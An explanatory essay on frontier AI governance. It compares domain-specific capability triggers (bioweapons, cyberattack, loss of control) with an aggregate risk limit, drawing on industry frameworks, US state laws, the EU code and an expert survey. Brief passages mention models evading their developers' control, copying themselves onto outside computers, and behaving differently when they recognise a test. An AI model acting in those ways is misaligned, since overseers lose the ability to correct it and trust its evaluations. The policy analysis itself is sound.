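# Why AI rules use separate triggers for each kind of danger instead of one overall risk number

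## What a domain trigger is and what a single risk number would be

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks. Governments and AI companies worry that the same abilities could help someone acquire a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that a model could escape its developers' control. Since late 2023, governments and companies have been writing rules to catch these dangers early. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company frameworks that year. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, and the European Union has a code of practice.

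These rules treat each kind of danger separately. A company tests a model for what it could contribute to a biological attack, for what it could contribute to hacking, and for signs that it might evade control. A bad result on any of these tests calls for extra precautions. Nobody has to add up the results, and the rules set no limit on the total probability of a catastrophe. Aircraft and nuclear regulators, by contrast, do set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Defenders of separate triggers for AI give four reasons: no one can credibly estimate the total risk, testing within one domain is easier, each domain has its own experts who should be responsible for its threshold, and separate limits are easier to read and enforce.

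### Risk, domains and developers

Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition, which is also the usual one in technical standards. A one-in-1,000 chance per year of an event that kills 10,000 people has an expected harm of ten deaths a year, as does a one-in-ten chance per year of an event that kills 100.

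A domain is one kind of danger that rule-writers treat as a unit, such as biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI companies whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its survey that year, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, found members converging on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third covers both systems that act against human intentions and AI that automates AI research. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three.

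According to the Forum, a danger belongs in these frameworks when the model adds something that existing tools such as search engines do not, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive suddenly or prove irreversible. The Forum states that an unlikely danger can still meet the credibility test. A domain is therefore included because experts can describe how the harm would happen, even if nobody has estimated its probability.

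A developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI. The three state laws set a compute threshold for these models, counting a model as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Most of the duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, for its most demanding obligations.

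A compute threshold only picks out which models deserve a closer look. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure and can be forecast before training starts, and they recommend using it only as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, similarly describes thresholds in general as imperfect but necessary for deciding whom a policy covers.

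### How a domain trigger works

A domain trigger is a condition in one domain, such as chemical weapons, that requires safeguards, reporting or a halt once it is met. Most triggers today are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do.

The developer begins with a scenario of harm, a step specialists call threat modelling. They can start from a disaster and ask how AI might help bring it about, or start from a model's abilities and ask how someone might abuse them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both, with the help of forecasts, expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises. The aim is to turn a broad worry, such as "AI and chemical weapons", into something specific enough to test. One of the Forum's examples is a person of low or moderate skill who makes a known chemical weapon with a model's help. A highly skilled team that designs a new biological weapon is a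 different scenario and would need a different test.

The developer next identifies the capability that the scenario needs. Most people who set out to make such a weapon would fail at particular points, so the developer asks which of those points a model could get them past. Repeating what a textbook contains would not help them much, but diagnosing why an attempt went wrong might.

The developer then needs a test for uplift, which is how much the AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with not having it. In the most direct design, researchers give two groups of novices a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Developers also use cheaper substitutes, such as written questions that a model answers by itself.

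The fourth step is to decide in advance how much uplift, or what score on the cheaper test, is too much. The Forum calls this limit an enabling capability threshold. A model below it goes ahead under ordinary precautions.

When a model crosses the line, the developer must add safeguards but may still be able to release it. The safeguards might include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and stronger security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer then applies a second threshold, which the Forum calls an acceptable training or deployment threshold, to judge whether the model is safe enough to train further or release with the safeguards in place. If it is not, the developer should pause or restrict it. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and considers it especially useful for dangers that have not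 yet appeared, because the developer commits to a response before it has a reason to want a lenient one.

Deciding whether a model is "safe enough" requires a baseline, and the Forum reports that its members have not agreed on one. A developer can compare against a fixed point in the past, which gives a stable benchmark but may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less strict. Or it can measure only the risk its own model adds to what already exists. Each release can then look harmless compared with the previous one while the overall risk rises, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

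A red line is a stricter kind of rule that prohibits a capability or behaviour regardless of safeguards. For example, a ban on any model that can copy itself onto outside computers without permission would be a red line if no amount of monitoring could earn an exemption. The definitions and framework duties in the three state laws contain no red lines. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois statute to securities law because it relies on disclosure and, on its face, gives the state no power to declare a model good or bad.

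### What a limit stated as a probability looks like

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, rather than what a model can do. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is one such failure in roughly 330,000 years. British nuclear regulators call the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Neither label applies between those figures.

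Each of these limits has a unit (an hour of flight, a year of one plant's operation) and a defined bad event. An AI equivalent would need both. Koessler and colleagues offer a template that caps, in percentage points, how much the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage may rise. They leave the amounts blank, and as of June 2024 they had found no company that appeared to have clear limits of this kind. To fill them in, someone would first have to decide which scenarios count, and then how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should matter, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

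Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. A risk model connects the two by setting out each step from what the AI can do to the harm that could result. In an invented example, suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a chemical attack that kills more than 50 people. Suppose also that 200 people a year attempt one, and that without AI each has a 1-in-10-million chance of succeeding. The yearly chance is then about 1 in 50,000, so a model could multiply each person's chance by five before the risk reached the limit. The capability threshold would be a fivefold uplift, or somewhat lower for safety. But if 2,000 people a year made the attempt, the risk would exceed the limit even without AI. This sensitivity to the estimates is a large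 part of why Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform the choice of a capability threshold but not determine it.

Unlike the threshold in that example, which applies to a single domain, an aggregate risk number would give the probability, or the expected harm, of catastrophe from all domains together. A regulator might require that a developer's models add no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an event in any domain that kills over 1,000 people. The developer would have to divide that allowance among the domains, perhaps 5 in 100,000 for biological weapons, 3 in 100,000 for cyberattack and 2 in 100,000 for loss of control. The sum of these probabilities is an upper bound on the chance that at least one of the events happens, and the true chance is lower if two of them could happen in the same year. To calculate expected harm, one multiplies each probability by the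 severity of the event and adds the results.

An aggregate risk number for AI would require more than the aviation and nuclear limits do. The aviation limit covers one class of failure during an hour of flight, and the nuclear limit covers a single plant. Neither caps the total harm from its industry. The limits are good evidence that regulators can work with very small probabilities, but weaker evidence that anyone has added up risks as an aggregate number would need.

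### Who sets what

California acted first. Governor Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The statute is the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. It turns on a definition of "catastrophic risk" with two parts. One is a severity floor, the amount of harm above which an outcome counts as catastrophic: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The other is a list of what the model must have been doing:

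- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's list is similar to the Frontier Model Forum's domains but not identical. The Forum's cyber domain is mostly about human attackers who use AI to do more damage. California's second item requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so its wording doesn't cover attacks that people direct with a model's help. The list also doesn't mention automated AI research.

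California's floor is also fairly low by some standards. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, uses "catastrophic" only for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. California's figure for people harmed is 50, and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds. Each must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer may use one tier of thresholds or several, and the statute does not set their levels or prescribe a test.

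New York and Illinois copied this design. New York's legislature passed a different version of its RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced the text with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws repeat, almost word for word, California's three items, its floor of 50 people or one billion dollars, and its clause on thresholds. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028 to check whether developers comply with the law, but companies still choose their own thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one regulatory template.

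None of the three definitions contains a probability. A risk counts if it is "foreseeable and material", and neither word has a number attached. The legislatures set only half of a risk threshold, specifying how bad an outcome must be but not how likely it may be.

Europe reached a similar division of labour through a different process. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission gave the development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risks, in a statement quoted by ASIS International. Under the Code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories set their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable and then decide whether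 to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must define measurable tiers in advance, based on what models can do, and may not loosen them when a release is near.

Regulators mostly name the domains, and developers write the triggers. In the American laws, regulators also set the minimum severity. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but neither the state laws' definitions nor the European commitment on acceptance gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

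The closest thing in European law to a judgement about total risk is the AI Act's article on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from the general-purpose models that the Code covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that this article requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's overall remaining risk to be acceptable. It gives no number for either.

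## The case for separate triggers

Much of the published defence of separate triggers comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members write many of the triggers and so have a stake in the design. The main text is the Forum's short paper *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025). That same month, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit brought together AI developers, the EU AI Office and people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's website carries an account of the discussion, which gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's.

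The Forum explicitly gives the reasons about estimation and testing. Its remarks on experts and enforcement are scattered across several papers, and the claims they support are too weak to justify separate triggers.

### Reasons about knowledge

Participants in Paris said that a threshold is useful when people can assess a model against it. To assess a model against a limit on total risk, someone would need a probability for every kind of catastrophe. According to the Forum, aviation regulators can set such limits because they have "empirical data and well-understood failure modes". AI developers have almost no past disasters to count, and their models may fail in ways nobody has seen. The harm also depends on how people and institutions respond. Any figure for total risk would therefore be mostly guesswork, and a rule should not depend on it.

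The Forum makes this argument against any limit stated as a probability, including a limit for one domain. A total is even harder to estimate, because it inherits the error in each domain's estimate and should also include dangers that nobody has modelled. The Forum repeated its judgement a year later in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), but it does not claim that good estimates will always be impossible. If robust methods are developed, it expects risk thresholds to offer "a more direct foundation for decision-making" than capabilities do. Some of the Paris participants were less willing to wait, and pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

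Some people outside the industry are also impatient with overall risk figures. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for the Breakthrough Journal by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, objects to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The two would rather examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers, which is roughly what threat modelling within a domain does. But their complaint is about careless estimates, and a careful one that showed its pathways might satisfy them.

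One argument for separate triggers is that a test needs a task, someone to attempt it and a result to compare with, and a specific kind of danger supplies all three. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the kinds of work on which testers can measure a model: generating ideas, acquiring materials, designing and troubleshooting, releasing the agent, and running research autonomously. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests an uplift test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack. Nobody can set up an equivalent exercise for "catastrophe" in general. Developers can already test for specific capabilities, and governments and other outsiders can run the same kind of test, so rules should depend on the results.

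The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to risk than training compute is. It concedes that a capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, and that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

### Reasons about institutions

Setting a threshold for a danger requires knowing where would-be attackers fail, and experts in one domain, such as biology, do not have that knowledge about another, such as network security. The quality of the evidence also differs between domains. Participants in Paris noted that cybercrime is an established problem while the dangers of autonomous AI are newer, and some warned against applying one standard to every domain. If the people who understand a danger best should decide when it has become serious, then each domain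 needs its own threshold and its own group responsible for it.

The Frontier Model Forum already uses roughly this approach, with separate thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. In discussions of the biosafety threshold, academics, companies and government participants converged on asking whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. For cyberattacks, the Forum found two common thresholds. A model crosses the first if it gives non-experts the same kind of help, and the second if it can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. The threat models behind these thresholds use ideas from the security industry, such as the "kill chain", which divides an attack into the steps an attacker must complete. The Forum's *Publications* page lists no general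 paper on thresholds after June 2025, while the cyber report followed in 2026.

None of this shows that experts should have the last word on thresholds. The Forum leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to "inclusive public discourse" and appropriate governance, and treats developers and specialists as contributors. Thresholds set by experts can also use probabilities or a shared scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* seeks common approaches to both capability and risk thresholds in biology. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies "each bringing its own expertise" set hazard levels for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control on a common scale.

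A rule works only if a company can tell when it applies and a regulator can show that it applied. A trigger for one kind of danger can name a specific event. For example, one of Meta's triggers, which the Forum reproduces, is a model that breaks into a well-protected corporate-scale network from start to finish without human help. A security tester can check whether a model did that. An overall probability depends on a long chain of assumptions, and a company that wants a lower figure can change one of them without visibly breaking a rule. Separate triggers should therefore be harder to evade and simpler to enforce.

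Again, the Forum supports only part of this argument. It argues that thresholds fixed in advance create accountability, and that without them safety decisions become "more ad hoc". This supports fixing thresholds early, but developers could fix a limit on probability just as early. Many triggers are also vaguer than Meta's. The Forum acknowledges that every biosafety threshold it reviewed relies on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers must judge for themselves what those words require.

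In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) gives some support for separate triggers by calling for "clear triggers for action" on AI and biosecurity, beyond voluntary safeguards. He is asking for triggers in his own field, which a government could provide with or without an overall limit.

### How the reasons relate to one another

Any one of these reasons could fail and the others would still hold. If a research group published a credible estimate of total risk, biologists would still know more about biological weapons than anyone else, and a regulator might still find it easier to prove that a model had broken into a test network than to prove that a probability was too high. If tests within a domain turned out to be unreliable because models behave differently when they recognise a test, the total would be no easier to estimate, and the institutional reasons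 would still hold because regulators would still want a rule they could read. If the public decided that specialists should not set the limits, legislators could set separate triggers themselves. If the triggers proved hard to enforce, the total would still be hard to estimate.

The two reasons about knowledge conflict in one respect. Domain tests currently measure what a model can do, and converting that into a probability of harm takes further assumptions. If better tests let testers make that conversion well, they could add up the probabilities for each domain, which would weaken the claim that nobody can estimate a total.

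Only the argument from estimation is an objection to using an overall risk number. The other three support separate triggers, but a regulator could accept them all and still cap the total risk.

None of the four arguments depends on the more radical claim that deaths, lost money and lost control are too different to compare. Someone could decide how many injuries are as bad as a million dollars of damage and still have no idea how probable either is. The arguments from testing, expertise and legibility are about who can find out what, and how easily, so they hold whether or not harms are comparable. The state laws already use both deaths and money to set their severity floor. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), that he and his co-authors borrowed that floor to define a major AI-enabled terrorist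 attack. Loss of control differs from deaths and lost money because it is a way for harm to come about. Its severity can be measured by the deaths and damage that would follow, unless one thinks that humans losing control is bad in itself.

### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how widely people share these views. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of the 379 experts invited took part. They were asked to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. The table gives the average score for the statements most relevant to separate triggers.

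| Statement (shortened) | Average |
|---|---|
| There should be a risk threshold above which risk is unacceptable | +1.25 |
| There should be different risk thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage | +1.22 |
| There should be different thresholds for different types of capabilities | +1.06 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
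| Companies may downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds | +1.44 |
| Unreliable methods of estimating risk make risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | +1.23 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | +1.21 |
| Because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

The score of +1.22 is for a statement about types of harm, so it doesn't show support for domain triggers. The same type of harm can occur in different domains, since a cyberattack and a biological attack can both kill people and destroy property. The statement closest to a domain trigger is the one about different types of capabilities, which was also supported, at +1.06.

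Respondents worried about risk estimates, as the Forum does, but they worried about equally over model evaluations, which gives little support to the argument from testing. Despite their doubts about estimates, they did not reject binding limits. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed with the last statement in the table, which is worded against a strict rule. They wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about release (+1.22), and they wanted companies to examine a system further if it exceeded a threshold (+1.49), a statement that only two of the 98 outscored.

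Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), or letting companies set them now and governments later (−1.03). They also leaned against governments setting them alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (+1.08). On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed (−0.03) that governments should set outer bounds while companies set the individual thresholds, which is close to the division of labour that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. They wanted input from academic institutions (+1.43) somewhat more than from AI companies (+1.12) or the general public (+0.66). No statement covered whether specialists in a domain should be responsible for its threshold.

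Private-sector respondents were neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), whereas the others leaned towards it (+0.70). They were less troubled by the limits of model evaluations, on which the companies' own triggers rely (+0.67 against +1.46), and less keen that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (+0.50 against +1.33). These differences could reflect experience with the evaluations or an interest in keeping control of them, and the scores don't show which. The private sector made up 21.6% of those who gave their sector, or about 25 people if all 116 who finished the survey answered that question.

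The experts' opposition to a single threshold (−0.67) does not show that they opposed a common unit for measuring risk. The two British nuclear thresholds, for example, are separate limits in the same unit. An AI regulator could likewise allow three expected deaths a year from biological misuse and one from cyberattack, and anyone could still compare the two limits or add them up. The questionnaire also included statements about having two or more tiers of risk threshold, so some respondents may have rejected a single threshold because they wanted several tiers. None of the 98 statements addressed whether anyone should add up the risks from different domains.

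Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. Every question was optional, and only 114 to 120 people answered those about how many thresholds there should be. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good tool, which may have implied that they are, and respondents may have understood terms such as "risk threshold" differently. The answers also date from 2024, before any of the three state laws existed.

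## The case for a common measure of risk

Separate triggers are compatible with a common measure of risk, but most of today's triggers share no unit. One might depend on how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, and another on how many steps of a network attack it completes. These quantities can't be added or directly compared.

The case for a common measure is that it would make a set of thresholds coherent. Thresholds are coherent if they treat equal risks equally and the risks they allow add up to a total that someone has accepted. Without a common unit, coherence can fail in three ways. First, developers can respect every trigger while the total risk has no limit. Second, one domain's trigger can allow more expected harm than another's. Third, some dangers can fall under no domain or several at once.

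### The uncapped total

Suppose a regulator recognises four domains and limits the chance of a catastrophe in each to 0.25% a year. Suppose also that a catastrophe in any of them would kill 10,000 people. Two developers submit models with these invented yearly risks:

| | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Loss of control | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.96% | passes |
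| Model B | 0.30% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.33% | fails |

Model A passes and Model B fails, although Model A's risks add up to almost three times Model B's.

The sum is only an upper bound on the chance that at least one catastrophe happens in a year. There is also a lower bound, the largest domain risk, because that one event would be enough. If p₁ to pₙ are the yearly probabilities in n domains, then:

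largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ chance of at least one catastrophe ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

Model A's total therefore lies between 0.24% and 0.96%, and Model B's between 0.30% and 0.33%. The ranges overlap, so Model A is not certain to be worse by this measure. If its four catastrophes always struck together, its total would be 0.24%. If they are independent, the total is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)⁴, or about 0.957%, nearly the full sum of 0.96%. Small risks have to be strongly linked before the total falls far below the sum. Expected harm is simpler, because the expected deaths from each event can be added whether or not the events coincide, as long as they kill different people. Model A's expected harm is 96 deaths a year and Model B's is 33.

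The total risk that separate limits allow also depends on how regulators divide up the dangers. Four limits of 0.25% allow up to 1%. If regulators split cyberattacks into those on power grids and those on banks, and gave each its own 0.25% limit, the total would rise to 1.25% without any change in the models. Koessler and colleagues say that a threshold should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk.

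Their example is American rocket launches, which used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, the industry switched to a single combined limit of 100 in a million. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the overall allowance barely changed. But a launch with a risk of 40 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other hazards would have failed under the old limits and would pass under the new one, just as Model B would pass under a combined limit of 1%. This is a closer precedent for an aggregate number than the aviation and nuclear limits, although all three hazards come from one launch and regulators have long experience measuring them.

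A limit on each developer also does not limit the number of developers. If five developers each used their full allowance of 1%, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would lie between 0.25% and 5%. If all twenty risks, four per developer, were independent, it would be about 4.9%, and over ten years it would reach about 39%. Assuming independence is too pessimistic for misuse, because the same few groups would make the attempts whichever model they used. The assumption fits loss of control somewhat better, since five systems can each escape separately, though developers who train their models in similar ways may make the same mistake.

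The overlap in misuse causes another problem. Suppose all five developers release equally capable models, and any one of them is enough for an attacker. Each developer can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, yet the five together account for the whole increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether the baseline for measuring a model's added risk should include competitors' models. They warn that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem. To cap that risk, a regulator would have to set an allowance for the whole industry and divide it among competing companies.

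### Uneven stringency

If two triggers allow different amounts of expected harm, a developer may spend its safety budget where it prevents less harm. Suppose a cyber catastrophe and a biological one would each kill 10,000 people. A strict cyber trigger requires the developer to keep the yearly risk at 0.05%, or five expected deaths a year. A lenient biological trigger allows 0.25%, or 25 expected deaths. The last ten million dollars spent on cyber safeguards lowers the cyber risk from 0.06% to 0.05%, which averts one expected death a year. Spending that money on biological safeguards instead would lower the biological risk from 0.25% to 0.20% and avert five.

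Moving the money would cut the total from 30 expected deaths a year to 26 at no extra cost. The triggers prevent this, because the developer would then breach the cyber trigger, and the biological trigger doesn't prompt it to do more. These figures are invented, but any two thresholds set without reference to each other could have the same flaw, and the people who set them would have no way of noticing.

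Koessler and colleagues make this one of their main arguments for risk thresholds. A limit on expected deaths or dollars of damage can be the same for cyber risks and for weapons, whereas companies may inadvertently set capability thresholds at different levels of risk. They concede that a company could get the same benefit by estimating its risks and spending accordingly, without setting any limit.

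However, equal limits do not guarantee the best use of the money, which in the example depends on how many deaths the next ten million dollars would avert. If cyber safeguards were very cheap, a stricter limit for cyber than for biology would make sense. A society may also want uneven limits for reasons of fairness. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. A common unit shows whether limits differ and by how much, but not whether the difference is justified.

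### Gaps and combinations

Ziosi and colleagues count the erosion of trust, discrimination and violations of privacy among the risks of frontier AI, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but the first three fall outside the domains that most company frameworks share. Other dangers require capabilities from two domains.

Suppose the triggers for chemical weapons and for cyberattack are both set at a fivefold uplift. A group plans to release a toxic chemical in a city and disable the ambulance dispatch system at the same time. A model triples the group's chance of making the chemical and triples its chance of breaking into the dispatch system. Testers in each domain measure a threefold uplift, so the model crosses neither trigger. If the plan needs both steps, and success at one doesn't affect the other, the model has made the whole plan nine times as likely to succeed.

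Severity can combine in the same way. Suppose the chemical alone would kill or seriously injure 40 people, and an hour without ambulances on an ordinary day would harm five. Neither attack alone reaches California's threshold of more than 50 people. Together they might harm 200, because nobody would reach the victims in time. California's definition could well cover the joint attack as a single incident, but a developer whose teams each test their own domain would have no test for it.

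Adding up domain risks does not fix this. If nobody has modelled the joint attack, the sum leaves it out too, and an aggregate risk number would look complete when it was not. It helps to start from the harm and ask which routes lead to it, whichever domains they cross. Koessler and colleagues sketch such a risk model, in which a terrorist group steals a model's weights and then uses the model to devise, develop and release a biological weapon. That route runs through computer security as well as biology. A common measure encourages this approach because it counts deaths however they come about, but developers could do the same with separate triggers if they looked for such routes.

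### When a trigger only requires safeguards

The comparison of Models A and B assumed that failing a test keeps a model off the market, but most triggers require only safeguards in the domain concerned. If the developer of Model B added filters that cut the biological risk from 0.30% to 0.20%, the model would pass with a total risk of at most 0.23%. The developer would spend some money and perhaps lose some time, but the public would still get the safer model. The trigger would also require safeguards where Model B was most dangerous, whereas a limit on the total would let the developer add them wherever they were cheapest.

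This is a good reply to the complaint that Model B is treated unfairly, but Model A still has a total risk of up to 0.96%, and its developer still does not have to add any safeguard. The reversal also returns in full when no adequate safeguard exists. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot filter what people ask of their own copies, and there may be no safeguard against loss of control that anyone trusts enough. A red line has the same effect by design.

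A regulator could instead combine the two kinds of limit. With a ceiling of 0.40% in any one domain and 0.50% overall, Model A would fail and Model B would pass. The domain ceiling would prevent a developer from concentrating all of the allowed risk in one kind of catastrophe. The scheme depends on someone estimating all four risks well enough to add them, and defenders of separate triggers doubt that anyone can.

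### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues try to keep much of the benefit of a common measure without making every decision depend on an unreliable estimate. In their three-step procedure, a company sets a risk limit, uses it to help choose capability thresholds, and then bases its decisions mainly on tests against those thresholds.

The second step needs a risk model. A complete model isn't feasible for a general-purpose technology, so they suggest beginning with a few key scenarios. The company then looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It can draw on near misses and small-scale harms, extrapolate trends, and check how much the result changes when an assumption changes.

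The procedure can produce capability thresholds that look unequal but permit the same risk. In the earlier chemical attack example, the limit was 1 in 10,000 a year and the risk without AI was about 1 in 50,000, which allowed a fivefold uplift. If cyberattacks of equal severity already had a 1-in-20,000 chance each year, the same limit would allow only a twofold uplift for cyber. A company that used a fivefold threshold in both domains would accept a 1-in-4,000 yearly chance of a cyber catastrophe, two and a half times the limit. Companies that use similar words for every domain, such as "significant" help to a novice, may be applying quite different safety standards.

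There are arguments for a risk limit besides consistent spending. Koessler and colleagues mainly argue that it concerns the harm society cares about, whereas a capability can turn out to be harmless. When they wrote, companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability could lead to a disaster than on how likely the disaster was. That can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. The paper also argues that a limit obliges a company to act on an estimate it might otherwise ignore. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A risk limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a detailed rule might lock in today's methods. But the regulator has to check each company's estimates case by case and may need to make its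 own.

Against this, they set four difficulties:

- **Estimation.** This is the main limitation. Besides the shortage of past incidents, the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.
- **Scope.** General-purpose AI resembles electricity in having countless effects that no developer could foresee or should answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can specify which effects count. They think a limit is most justified for single events that cause large-scale harm with no other company in between that could be held accountable.
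- **Incentives.** A company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Splitting the work would make this harder, for instance by asking one assessor how much a model helps with acquiring materials for a weapon and another how much it helps with release.
- **Values.** Someone has to decide how much to value a human life, or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

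They want risk limits only to inform capability thresholds, so expert judgement and principles of safe design would also count. A company might find that a capability threshold permits more risk than its limit, but keep the threshold because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. Risk limits could also have a direct role alongside capability thresholds. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

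This flexibility makes the proposal workable with poor estimates, but it also means the proposal does less to make the rules coherent. Strictness would vary less if companies used comparable limits across domains and mostly kept to them. Total risk would still have no cap unless someone chose the domain limits to add up to an accepted figure, which none of the three steps includes.

### Composite scores and risk budgets

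Some proposals would use a number to set the controls on a model directly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under those rules, a bank weights its assets by risk and must hold more capital against the riskier ones. Mehta would give each AI model that a company uses internally an "effective compute-at-risk" score. This is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, with an autonomy factor of 0.5 and a reach factor of 0.25, would score 5 × 10^25.

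A high score would bring more independent audits, tighter isolation from networks, fewer tools and slower deployment. A low score on a second measure, which tracks how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to provoke it, would do the same. A third measure counts hours of expert testing, with more weight for testers who have more access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with ordinary access counts one-fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. A government coordinator would combine all the leading developers' scores and tighten the controls when capabilities across the industry rose quickly. This would address the problem of five compliant developers, which a threshold for a single model cannot address.

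The score does not measure risk in the usual sense, however, because it includes neither the probability nor the severity of a harm. A model that gives expert help with pathogens but has little autonomy and few users would score low. Mehta's proposal retains domain triggers alongside the composite score. Separate working groups would respond to reports on cyberattack, on biological and chemical weapons, on loss of control, and on theft or sabotage of models. A dangerous result on a capability test could tighten the controls at once, whatever the score.

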